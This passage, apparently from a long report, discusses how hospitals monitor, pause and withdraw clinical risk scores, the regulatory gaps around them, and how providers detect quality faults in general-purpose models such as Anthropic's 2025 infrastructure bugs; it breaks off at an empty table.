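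OwnYourAI reports that the impact review led Stanford to change the workflow because some process measures had missed their thresholds. More patients then had the follow-up they needed. A hypothetical example shows why the cause of a missed threshold matters. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, 300 answer the questionnaire, 120 of those have symptoms, doctors refer 60, and 45 have the test. If the clinic could get 600 patients to answer and the later rates stayed the same, about 90 would have the test. Retraining the model would not get more patients to answer, and a hospital that looked only at the low number of tests might retire an accurate model.

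OwnYourAI also mentions an acceptance band of 75% to 125% for decisions about retraining or retirement, apparently relative to expected performance. On that reading, if Stanford expected 40% of a tool's alerts to be correct, it would consider retraining or retiring the tool if the share fell below 30% or rose above 50%. The upper limit makes sense because accuracy well above expectations may mean that clinicians' actions have leaked into the scores or that alerts have changed the labels.

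Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring takes effort and money that smaller health systems may lack, and that departments can define success differently. A vascular clinic might judge the artery tool by the number of new diagnoses, while primary care doctors might care more about the extra work it creates. A plan has to settle such disagreements before a review, or people will argue about the metric instead of acting on it.

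### The harm of leaving a tool on or turning it off

A pause is worthwhile if a faulty tool is likely to do more harm than its absence would. Let *q* be the probability that the tool is faulty, *B* the harm it prevents each week if it is sound, and *H* the harm it causes each week if it is faulty. The expected benefit of leaving it on is

(1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *H*,

so the hospital should pause it when *q* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *H*).

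Suppose a tool would cause one serious harm a week if it were faulty. If it would prevent four a week when working properly, the hospital should pause it only when more than 80% sure of a fault. If it would prevent only one every four weeks, a 20% chance of a fault is enough. Hospitals should therefore pause a tool with no demonstrated benefit on fairly weak suspicion, and those that never measured the benefit will struggle to decide.

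By a rough estimate from the Michigan validation, Epic's first sepsis model flagged about 17 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time each month, along with more than 550 patients without sepsis. Pausing the model for a month would have meant losing at most about 17 useful warnings, and probably fewer, since an alert would not have led to earlier treatment for some of these patients. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how nurses would have used the time freed by the pause.

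Other tools may be more valuable. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of alerts that automatically call a hospital's rapid response team to a deteriorating patient. The alerts were associated with more calls to the team and fewer deaths among inpatients. This doesn't prove that the alerts saved lives. However, a hospital that switched them off would lose the automatic call as well as the prediction, and would need another way to call the team.

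*B* also depends on what staff would use instead. *Clinical Implementation of an AI Early Warning System Algorithm* (Meehan, Core and colleagues, 2024) compared Epic's Deterioration Index at the Mayo Clinic with MEWS, a simple score based on blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. In data from past patients, the Deterioration Index predicted death much better, with an AUC of 0.89 against 0.69. In a pilot covering 2,206 hospital stays, a Deterioration Index score above 60 flagged 60% of adverse events, and 18% of the patients flagged had one.

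Even so, 59% of the 44 nurses who answered a survey said the index did not help with care, compared with 19% of the 47 doctors and other senior clinicians. Nurses preferred MEWS. Users complained that some chronically ill patients had high scores all the time, while others who were visibly getting worse had low ones.

MEWS is a good fallback because nurses can calculate it at the bedside when a data feed fails, and at Mayo they already knew how. A hospital that had dropped its manual score years earlier would have to retrain staff during the emergency. The fallback also should not depend on whatever has broken. A second computer score that uses laboratory results is no help if the laboratory feed has stopped.

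### Switching off and switching back on

Published advice mostly agrees on when to suspend a tool. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, which covers AI in reproductive health, recommends doing so when required inputs are missing or performance leaves preset limits. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds a confirmed adverse event or a request from the research ethics board. There is little evidence on where to set the limits, but *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests two, one for a warning and one for stopping. This seems sensible for noisy measures, because a small fall in accuracy can start an investigation while staff keep using the tool.

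Someone must also have the authority to act at any hour. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations where a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility for each model. This brings together the right knowledge, but in an emergency each may expect another to decide. Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a vendor's guide, recommends letting the system's owner or the clinical safety lead disable a tool without waiting for a committee, and reviewing the decision afterwards. A mistaken pause of a few hours is usually easier to undo than the effects of a week of wrong scores.

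If alerts stop when a hospital pauses or retires a model, a nurse can't tell whether a patient is at low risk or is no longer being assessed, and may take the silence as reassurance. The patient's record should show that the score is unavailable, and the hospital should tell staff when the fault began, whether earlier scores were wrong, and what to use instead. For permanent withdrawals, the *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* also advises agencies to plan what happens to the data and to document what they learned.

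The model can keep running silently during a pause, which lets the hospital test a repair on live patient data. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that hospitals using PACS-AI, an open platform for medical imaging models, put a model that breaches its limits into silent mode for revalidation and roll back the deployment if that doesn't resolve the problem. Rolling back works well if an update caused the problem, but it would not have helped with the sepsis model in spring 2020, when the cause was a change in the patients.

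Censinet recommends three conditions for bringing a paused tool back into use: evidence that the cause of the fault is gone, a successful silent run, and approval from the clinical owner. The first matters most when a fault seems to disappear by itself. For example, the number of alerts can drop because a wave of infection has ended, and the same threshold will then fail in the next wave.

### Documented withdrawals

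Few published accounts describe a hospital or a profession giving up a prediction tool. These are the clearest cases.

| Tool | What prompted the withdrawal | How long it took | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis alert at Michigan, paused in 2020 | A surge in alerts | Three to four weeks from the first Covid-19 patient | Nothing reported; the alert later returned |
| The same model at Michigan, replaced in 2024 | A new version from Epic | Over three years from publication of its low accuracy | Epic's second version |
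| EuroSCORE | Growing overprediction of deaths | About 13 years | EuroSCORE II |
| Emergency department volume model at UW Health | The hospital no longer needed it | Not reported | More staff every day |
| Race-adjusted kidney-function equations in the United States | Unfair effects on Black patients | About two years from task force to national transplant rule | A race-neutral equation |

UW Health, a Wisconsin health system, used a model to predict busy days at one of its emergency departments so that managers could call in an extra physician. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) explains that patient numbers later rose and the hospital increased its regular staffing, so managers no longer had an extra shift to decide on. The hospital retired the model after a review of its purpose. Accuracy checks would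 not have led to that decision, because the model was still working properly.

Liao and colleagues count ten deployments and two retirements across nine applications. They use "retirement" only for tools that a hospital no longer needs, not for those removed because of errors or poor performance. Both retirements are therefore successes by definition, and the paper doesn't report how many tools the health system removed because they failed.

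Hospitals also drop tools for commercial reasons. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes health systems abandoning products that patients ignored or that Epic's own software had made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and fall-detection cameras at Renown. These products are not risk scores, but a hospital could lose interest in a risk score for the same reasons, however accurate it is.

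*Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes* reviews research on health innovations in general, which divides withdrawals into rejecting a practice and substituting a better one. Substitution is easier on staff because they have a replacement to use. EuroSCORE and the old sepsis model were both withdrawn by substitution, and both stayed in use for years after their faults had appeared. If a hospital will withdraw a model only once a better one arrives, how long its patients are exposed to the old model's faults depends on the developer's timetable.

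The published cases also can't show how often hospitals withdraw tools, because a hospital that quietly switches off a failed product has little reason to write about it. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), which records expert discussions at a 2024 symposium, notes that there are few standard protocols for managing models over their lifetimes, including deciding when to retire them. None of the accounts in the table measured what happened to a hospital's patients after it turned off an alert. It is therefore unknown how quickly staff resume looking for the signs themselves, or whether those who have only worked with the alert can do so as well as their older colleagues.

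### The race-adjusted kidney equations

Replacing the equations used to estimate kidney function is the best-documented attempt to repair harm that a tool had already done. Doctors rarely measure kidney function directly, so they use an equation to calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) from a blood test and characteristics such as age and sex. Many of these equations also included race, and gave Black patients higher estimates than non-Black patients with the same blood test result, age and sex.

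In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their kidney function falls to about 20 on this scale. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that a race term could make Black patients reach that point later. In a widely used equation from 2009, the term raised the estimate by about 16%, so a Black patient's official figure would reach 20 only when the estimate without the term had fallen to about 17.2. A patient whose kidney function fell by 2 points a year would lose about 1.4 years of waiting time.

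In 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force, which recommended a race-neutral equation. In June 2022, the national transplant network required transplant programmes to use race-neutral calculations for all new registrations. This requirement did not cover Black patients already on the list, whose start dates still reflected the old estimates. Transplant centres then had to correct those patients' waiting times.

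*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports the correction's results at one centre as of April 2024. Of 274 eligible Black patients, 61 had already left the list, died or received a transplant. Among the 213 still waiting, about half (109) gained waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years and the mean was 2.7, with a range from one month to 21 years. The other 104 gained none because the centre did not have the laboratory records it needed.

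The harm came from including race in the equations from the start and from a rule that tied transplant waiting time to the result, not from dataset shift. A hospital could have compared inputs and scores with their baseline every day without finding anything wrong. Turning off the old equation protected future patients, but helping earlier ones meant recalculating the results behind old decisions, which was possible only where someone had kept the inputs. A hospital that retires a risk score should therefore keep the scores, the inputs and a record of the decisions they influenced, especially if the score affected access to scarce treatment.

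### Keeping a useless tool or withdrawing a useful one

A hospital can keep a model too long or retire it too early. Computer-aided detection in mammography is an example of the first mistake, although it marks suspicious areas on images rather than predicting future events. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* reports that the FDA approved the first such product in 1998, and that these programs then became routine in breast cancer screening in many countries. Early studies found that they modestly increased detection. Almost 20 years after the first approval, studies using national registries found no significant improvement in the accuracy of readings. Incorrect prompts could also cause the better readers to miss more cancers, lowering their sensitivity by up to 14.5 percentage points.

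The registry studies can't establish whether the software had stopped helping or had never helped much in everyday use. Either way, finding out whether it helped would have required comparing readers who used it with readers who didn't, rather than checking whether its marks were as accurate as at launch. Such comparisons are uncommon. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, so keeping a useless tool is probably the more frequent mistake.

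A strict rule about accuracy makes a hospital more likely to retire a useful tool, because an alert that prevents an event looks like a false alarm. If treatment prevents half of the events among flagged patients, the share of correct alerts falls to half of the expected figure. A hospital that mechanically applied a lower limit of 75% of that figure would retire the tool because its alerts had helped prevent events. None of the documented withdrawals is known to have happened for this reason, but hospitals rarely collect the data that would show it.

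The hospital would probably not discover its mistake afterwards either. Suppose the tool prevents 200 events among 10,000 patients, and 380 still occur. Turning it off would raise the overall event rate from 3.8% to 5.8%, which managers could easily attribute to sicker patients. If the model kept scoring patients without showing alerts, managers would see that the whole increase was among patients who would have triggered one.

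A hospital should pause a model immediately for breaching an accuracy limit only when there is direct evidence of danger, such as a broken input or a harmed patient. Otherwise, it should first check whether staff have been treating flagged patients differently, because preventing the predicted events can make the model look less accurate. If the cause is still unclear, the hospital can turn off the alerts in a few randomly chosen wards while the model runs silently there. Limiting the test to a few wards reduces the number of patients who lose alerts that may be helping them. If high-scoring patients have more events in those wards than elsewhere, the alerts are working and should be turned back on. If not, the hospital can recalibrate or retire the model.

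## Who does the monitoring: hospitals, vendors and regulators

A hospital that wants to check or repair a prediction tool usually lacks some of the information it needs. It has the patient outcomes but may not know the tool's formula. The vendor knows the formula, the training data and what changed in the latest version, but must get outcomes from its customers. Regulators see what manufacturers submit and what people report, and for many risk scores they receive neither. When Epic's sepsis alerts surged in spring 2020, each hospital could see only its own alerts, so the extent of the surge became clear only through a study of 24 hospitals.

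### What hospitals say they check

The best figures on practice come from a federally funded survey of American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using them in 2024, 80% got at least some from their record software vendor. The survey also asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

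| Type of check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or a few | None | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 3% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 5% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 3% | 18% |

The figures for "none" are what remains after subtracting the other answers. Very few respondents said their hospital checked nothing, but many didn't know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

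A study by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* gave lower numbers, which news reports often quote. According to Healthcare Dive, it found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those hospitals tested them locally for accuracy and 44% tested them for bias. The federal figures for 2023 are almost the same, at 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, if they count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. They rise to 80% and 73% if they count every hospital that had tested at least a few. The claim that fewer than half of hospitals test for bias therefore depends on the stricter count, and by that count the share had risen to 57% by 2024.

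Even the stricter figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor their models. About half of the hospitals invited answered the survey, and the question set no standard for how often a hospital had to check a model or what it had to measure, so a single look at the number of alerts could count as monitoring. A large health system could also evaluate a model once and report the result for all its hospitals, although the accuracy of Epic's sepsis models varied widely between sites. In their interviews, Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced plan for maintaining models, which suggests that much of this monitoring is informal.

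Hospitals often split responsibility for evaluating models. In the federal survey, 74% named more than one person or group as accountable, and a quarter named four. They most often named special committees (66%) and least often IT staff (41%). Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. The comparison holds only if each group has its own task. The survey didn't cover whether they did, or which group could switch a model off.

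### What small hospitals do without

The averages combine kinds of hospital that differ widely. The table's first column covers all hospitals, and the others cover only those that use predictive models. Critical access hospitals are remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds.

| Hospitals, 2024 | Use predictive models | Test all or most for accuracy | Test all or most for bias | Monitor all or most after launch |
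|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals testing their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in multi-hospital systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The fall could be due to chance, since fewer than 200 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used models, but the gap between the two groups clearly widened.

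Nong and colleagues found a similar pattern. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals which built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals which used models from their health record vendor. So the hospitals that know least about how a model works are also less likely to test it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the researchers' suggested reasons, including cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires testing.

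Few people have measured how much staff time monitoring takes. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) did so at Stanford, in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning*. Auditing two models took 115 hours of staff time over 8 to 10 months, or about three weeks' work for one person. A large hospital can spare that for an important model, but the hours covered one audit rather than continuous monitoring, and Stanford already employed people who knew how to do it. If each of the 731 hospitals using Epic's second sepsis model spent 115 hours checking it, the total would be about 84,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work, much of it duplicated.

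Small hospitals also have too few cases, a problem that money would not solve. At the Boston rate of sepsis, a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need six years to collect enough cases for a calibration plot, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model.

Pooling data between hospitals would help with both problems. In the earlier control-chart example, twenty small wards that combined their counts could detect a 10% fall in the event rate in about ten weeks instead of four years, provided the rate had fallen in all of them. Pooling would not reveal a broken laboratory feed at one hospital, so each hospital would still need its own daily checks on inputs and alerts, which take little statistical skill. Measuring accuracy and calibration is harder, and is better suited to an organisation with data from many hospitals, such as a vendor, a health system or a regulator.

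### Which risk scores the FDA regulates

In the United States, the FDA's powers over software depend on whether it is legally a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, lists the four conditions that software for clinicians must meet to be excluded from that definition. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work from ordinary medical information and offer recommendations without directing the clinician's decision. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, which the FDA considers unlikely when a decision is urgent.

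A tool that gives only one answer fails the third condition. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce device law against it. The guidance and a presentation by two FDA officials, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), show which tools are subject to enforcement.

| What the software does | FDA's position |
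|---|---|
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, using the patient's medical information | Regulates it as a device |
| Predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily measurements | Regulates it as a device |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Regulates it as a device |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
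| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, to help plan before the operation | Does not intend to enforce device rules |

By these examples, Epic's sepsis alert is a device, and an hourly warning system like CHARTwatch is too if a company sells it in the United States. A readmission score that staff consult at discharge is probably not a device, although the heart-failure example leaves some doubt.

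The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the version it replaced. The 2022 guidance said that a risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the new version drops this statement. It adds that the FDA can still change its mind, because it declined to enforce the rules instead of redefining what counts as a device.

This line makes sense for judging whether a clinician can catch a single bad recommendation, but it does little to catch drift. A surgeon with a week to study a predicted risk of 8% can check that the patient's age and test results are right, but can't tell from one patient that the model now predicts more than twice as many deaths as occur, as EuroSCORE did by 2011. The lung-transplant example is especially awkward because the model Schnellinger and colleagues studied for that operation overpredicted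 deaths and ranked patients poorly. The FDA also leaves alone the slow predictions, whose errors take longest to show.

### Incident reports and recalls

For devices it regulates, the FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Further requirements apply to some kinds of device, such as a monitoring plan for a sepsis device. But in a review that Dolin and colleagues cite, only 9% of registered AI tools had a surveillance plan.

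Incident reports work best when something visibly breaks. A sepsis model with 60% sensitivity should miss 40 of every 100 septic patients. If its sensitivity falls to 33%, it will miss 67, but nobody can say which 27 patients it would have caught before. The vendor had already disclosed that the model misses some patients, so a doctor who reviews any one of those cases has no malfunction to report. The decline is visible only in the model's sensitivity, and calculating that requires counting the cases it caught as well as those it missed.

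In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined adverse-event reports for AI devices and concluded that the FDA's reporting system is inadequate for judging the devices' safety. Recalls offer a little more information. Lee, Patel and colleagues found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that 60 of 950 authorised devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear so soon are more likely to have been there at launch than to come from gradual drift, so better testing or a silent run might have caught some.

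The low number of recalled devices is not evidence that the other 890 stayed accurate, because manufacturers recall a device after finding a fault, and slow drift is hard to find without data on patient outcomes. Most authorised AI devices analyse images, so recalls are weak evidence about risk scores. Tools that the FDA has chosen not to regulate may never appear in the figures.

*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has commissioned a surveillance system for AI devices, apparently from ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation. More than 1,600 AI devices are now authorised, and there is no central way to track how they perform in use. The new system could pool data as small hospitals need, but only if those hospitals send it scores and outcomes. If it collects only incident reports, it will miss the same kinds of failure as before.

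### The repeal of model cards

A second set of federal rules applies to electronic record software, whether or not the tools inside it are devices. Since January 2025, record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool to earn federal certification. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this information, known as a model card, to a nutrition label.

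The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has now repealed both requirements. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and most of the rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC kept the repeal even though it scaled back other parts of its proposal. The proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes only 14.

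According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, though that figure includes savings from many changes unrelated to AI.

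The first reason is true but mostly irrelevant. A large majority of public comments opposed the repeal, and some pointed out that the people who actually read the cards were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. A hospital committee needs the vendor's stated accuracy to judge whether a tool has performed worse since launch. The third reason is even weaker, because the FDA had announced nine months earlier that it would not oversee some of these risk scores.

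A vendor that wants to keep its tool outside device regulation still has a reason to disclose much of what was on the card. It must let clinicians review the basis for the tool's recommendations, and for that purpose the FDA guidance recommends describing the tool's intended patients, inputs, training data and validation results. Nonalgorithmic therefore overstates the loss when it concludes that the information will now exist only where a hospital's contract demands it. However, the guidance's list does not include a plan for maintaining and monitoring the tool, which is the part of the card a hospital needs most after launch.

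### Voluntary guidance and European law

American hospitals also have voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In September 2025 the two organisations advised hospitals to monitor the quality of their AI tools continuously, assess them for bias, and share reports of safety problems confidentially. The guidance counters the belief that monitoring is unnecessary, but small hospitals still lack the staff and patient cases they need to do it.

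European law puts more duties on the manufacturer. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, manufacturers must systematically collect and analyse data on how their devices perform in use and report serious incidents. For devices above the lowest risk class, they must update a safety report at least every two years, or every year for the higher classes. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally above the lowest class, and the rule makes no exception for predictions that are not urgent.

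The EU's AI Act adds duties for hospitals. The provider of a high-risk system must run a monitoring system, and the hospital, as deployer, must watch how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and tell the provider if it appears dangerous. This comes closest to assigning duties to those with the relevant information, since the hospital must report what only it can see. For AI in medical devices, the Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to allow a delay until August 2028. As of December 2026, neither date has arrived, so there is no evidence yet on whether hospitals will do this work or only document it.

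### Should monitoring be mandatory?

The main argument for a legal duty is that the people who could find a fault often gain nothing by looking. A vendor that publishes a fall in accuracy may lose sales, and a hospital that discovers one may become liable for the harm. Patients can't choose a hospital that monitors its models, because they have no way of knowing which ones do. Contracts can help, and Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts at purchase and again with every update. A large health system can insist on such terms, but a remote hospital with 20 beds probably has to sign what the vendor offers.

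Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, shows what an authority can learn when it has the records. It is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved 58% of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. The 58% isn't an error rate if the software was meant to pass doubtful cases to people, but nobody could have raised the question without records of both decisions. In the first three months, Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors. These demands became public only through a lawsuit.

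The argument against a duty to monitor is that it would weigh most on small hospitals and new vendors. An audit takes about as long for a hospital with 50 beds as for one with 500, so a uniform requirement could lead small hospitals to give up useful tools or to buy everything from the one vendor that includes compliance in the price. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that fewer requirements will lower barriers to entry and give hospitals more choice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a similar case about devices that use generative AI, for which the FDA is still consulting on monitoring after sale. It warns that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction", whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

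The survey gives some reason to doubt that large vendors owe their advantage to disclosure rules. In 2024, before the model-card requirement began, 90% of the leading record vendor's customers already used predictive models, compared with 50% of other vendors' customers. That 40-point gap must have other causes, such as the convenience of a tool that comes with the record software, and repealing the requirement won't remove them. The concern about small hospitals is better founded, because accuracy audits cost far more than model cards.

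Most of that concern disappears if the vendor is responsible for monitoring and its duty grows with the number of patients its model scores. A company whose model runs in hundreds of hospitals can spread the cost of one pooled analysis across all of them, and a start-up with three customers would have to do much less. Each hospital would have to send scores and outcomes in a standard form and monitor its own data feeds. Others should see the results too, given how differently Epic and the Michigan researchers measured the same sepsis model. Publishing each site's accuracy, with the outcome definition and counting method, would let a hospital too small to run its own study compare itself with similar hospitals.

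## Detecting faults in a released general-purpose model

A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers sees more of the model's use than the vendor of a sepsis score usually does. Every question and answer passes through those servers, so the company doesn't have to ask customers what the model produced. But it rarely learns the outcome, such as whether the model's medical advice was right or a contract it drafted held up in court.

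| | Sepsis score | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One event, defined before launch | Different for each task, and often a matter of opinion |
| Outcome label | Usually in the record within days or weeks | Rarely recorded anywhere |
| Population | Patients whose ages and diagnoses are on file | Anyone, for purposes the provider may not know |
| Version | One formula until the hospital installs another | The model, its instructions and the software that runs it can each change at any time |
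| Output | The same inputs give the same score | The same question can get different answers |
| Who holds the data | The hospital has scores and outcomes, and the vendor has the formula | The provider has the conversations, and deployers and users see the results |

If the provider instead publishes the model for others to download and run, it loses the conversations as well.

### Which hospital checks still work

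The checks that depend least on outcomes carry over best.

| Hospital check | Use for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Log of upstream changes | Works directly, if it also covers instructions, default settings and servers |
| Daily counts of errors and outputs | Works directly for crashes, delays and sudden changes in the length of answers |
| Control chart | Works directly once there is a failure rate to plot |
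| Reports from staff | Works, with users in place of staff |
| Silent run | Works for single answers, but not for long conversations, because a user's next message depends on the last answer |
| Sensitivity and share of correct alerts | Needs a substitute for the outcome label |
| Accuracy by patient group | Needs other groups, such as the product, the server or the kind of task |
| AUC and calibration of the whole model | Fails, because there is no single event to predict |

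Comparing recent inputs with a baseline is also less useful for a language model. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) explains that hospitals monitor a conventional model because they expect dataset shift to make it worse. A language model has not been fitted to one hospital's patients, so a change in its inputs is weaker evidence of a fault. It can still go out of date. A model trained before a change in treatment guidelines may keep recommending the old treatment, even though users' questions look the same.

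There is no agreed set of substitutes. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into six kinds of monitoring: whether the system works, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. The report found no trusted standards for methods or tools. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report collects expert opinion and doesn't measure how many companies do each kind of monitoring, so there is no equivalent of the federal survey of hospitals.

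### Replaying a fixed set of tasks

One substitute for outcome labels is a set of tasks with known answers, such as programming problems with automatic tests and questions about a supplied document. The provider gives these tasks to the live model every day and tracks the share it completes correctly. Because the tasks stay the same, a drop in that share can't be due to a change in what users ask.

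Faults that affect few users are hard to detect this way. Suppose the model succeeds on 90% of 500 tasks. The standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. A fault then cuts success to 50% in 1% of traffic and leaves the rest unchanged. The average falls by 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 points, less than a third of the standard error. Only about five of the 500 tasks would meet the fault, and two more than usual would fail. The provider would need about 22,500 tasks to make a 0.4-point fall twice the standard error.

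But if the provider draws 100 tasks from the affected traffic alone, about 50 succeed instead of 90. The standard error is at most 5 points, so the fault is obvious.

A general-purpose model's average performance can hide a fault that affects a small share of its users, just as a hospital tool's average accuracy can hide a loss in one group of patients, but the number of people affected can be much larger. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, so a fault affecting one per cent of them would reach five million people.

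Using the same tasks each time makes the results somewhat less noisy, because only tasks whose outcomes vary between runs add to the error. If 425 tasks always succeed, 25 always fail and 50 succeed half the time, the average is still 90% but the standard error of a run is 0.7 points, which is still too large to detect a 0.4-point fall in one run.

The provider doesn't know in advance which 1% of traffic to test. It could divide the traffic into 100 equal slices and run 100 tasks in each. An alarm for any slice with fewer than 75 successes would almost never go off by chance or miss a fall to 50%. This works only if one of the slices matches the fault. Suppose the provider divides traffic by subject, but the fault is in a server that handles one request in 100 across all subjects. Success then falls by 0.4 percentage points in every slice, and no alarm goes off.

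*Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes grouping tasks by the capability they share, since a language model uses the same abilities in many tasks. A hospital with ten tools that all summarise records could then pool the evidence from them, as it might pool data from small wards. This would help it notice if a new version of the model summarises badly, but would not help much with a fault in one type of server.

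### Faults in Claude that tests missed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described two episodes in which faults affected only part of its traffic. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces one of them, a decline in answer quality in August and early September 2025, to three bugs in the systems that run the models. The first began on 5 August, when the company's software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software exclude the most likely next word when generating an answer.

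Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so what users experienced depended on where their requests went. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the early complaints looked like normal variation. They rose sharply on 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Anthropic did not immediately connect the rise in complaints to the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first of the three bugs affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

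As a rough estimate based on the earlier example, if success on misrouted requests had fallen from 90% to 50%, the average would have dropped by 0.3 points in early August and by 6.4 points in the worst hour. A 6.4-point drop is almost five standard errors on 500 tasks, but the provider would see it only if the replayed tasks went through the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic has since made its evaluations more sensitive and started running them on its production systems.

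Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's explanation of why its evaluations missed the decline. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result will then record a success, even if the user saw the model make several mistakes before reaching it. Counting failed steps and retries would make the test more sensitive.

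Anthropic's privacy rules also made the bugs harder to find. They restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the answers they needed. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

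A similar episode followed in spring 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the agent worse.

| Date of change | What changed | Whom it affected | What tests found before release |
|---|---|---|---|
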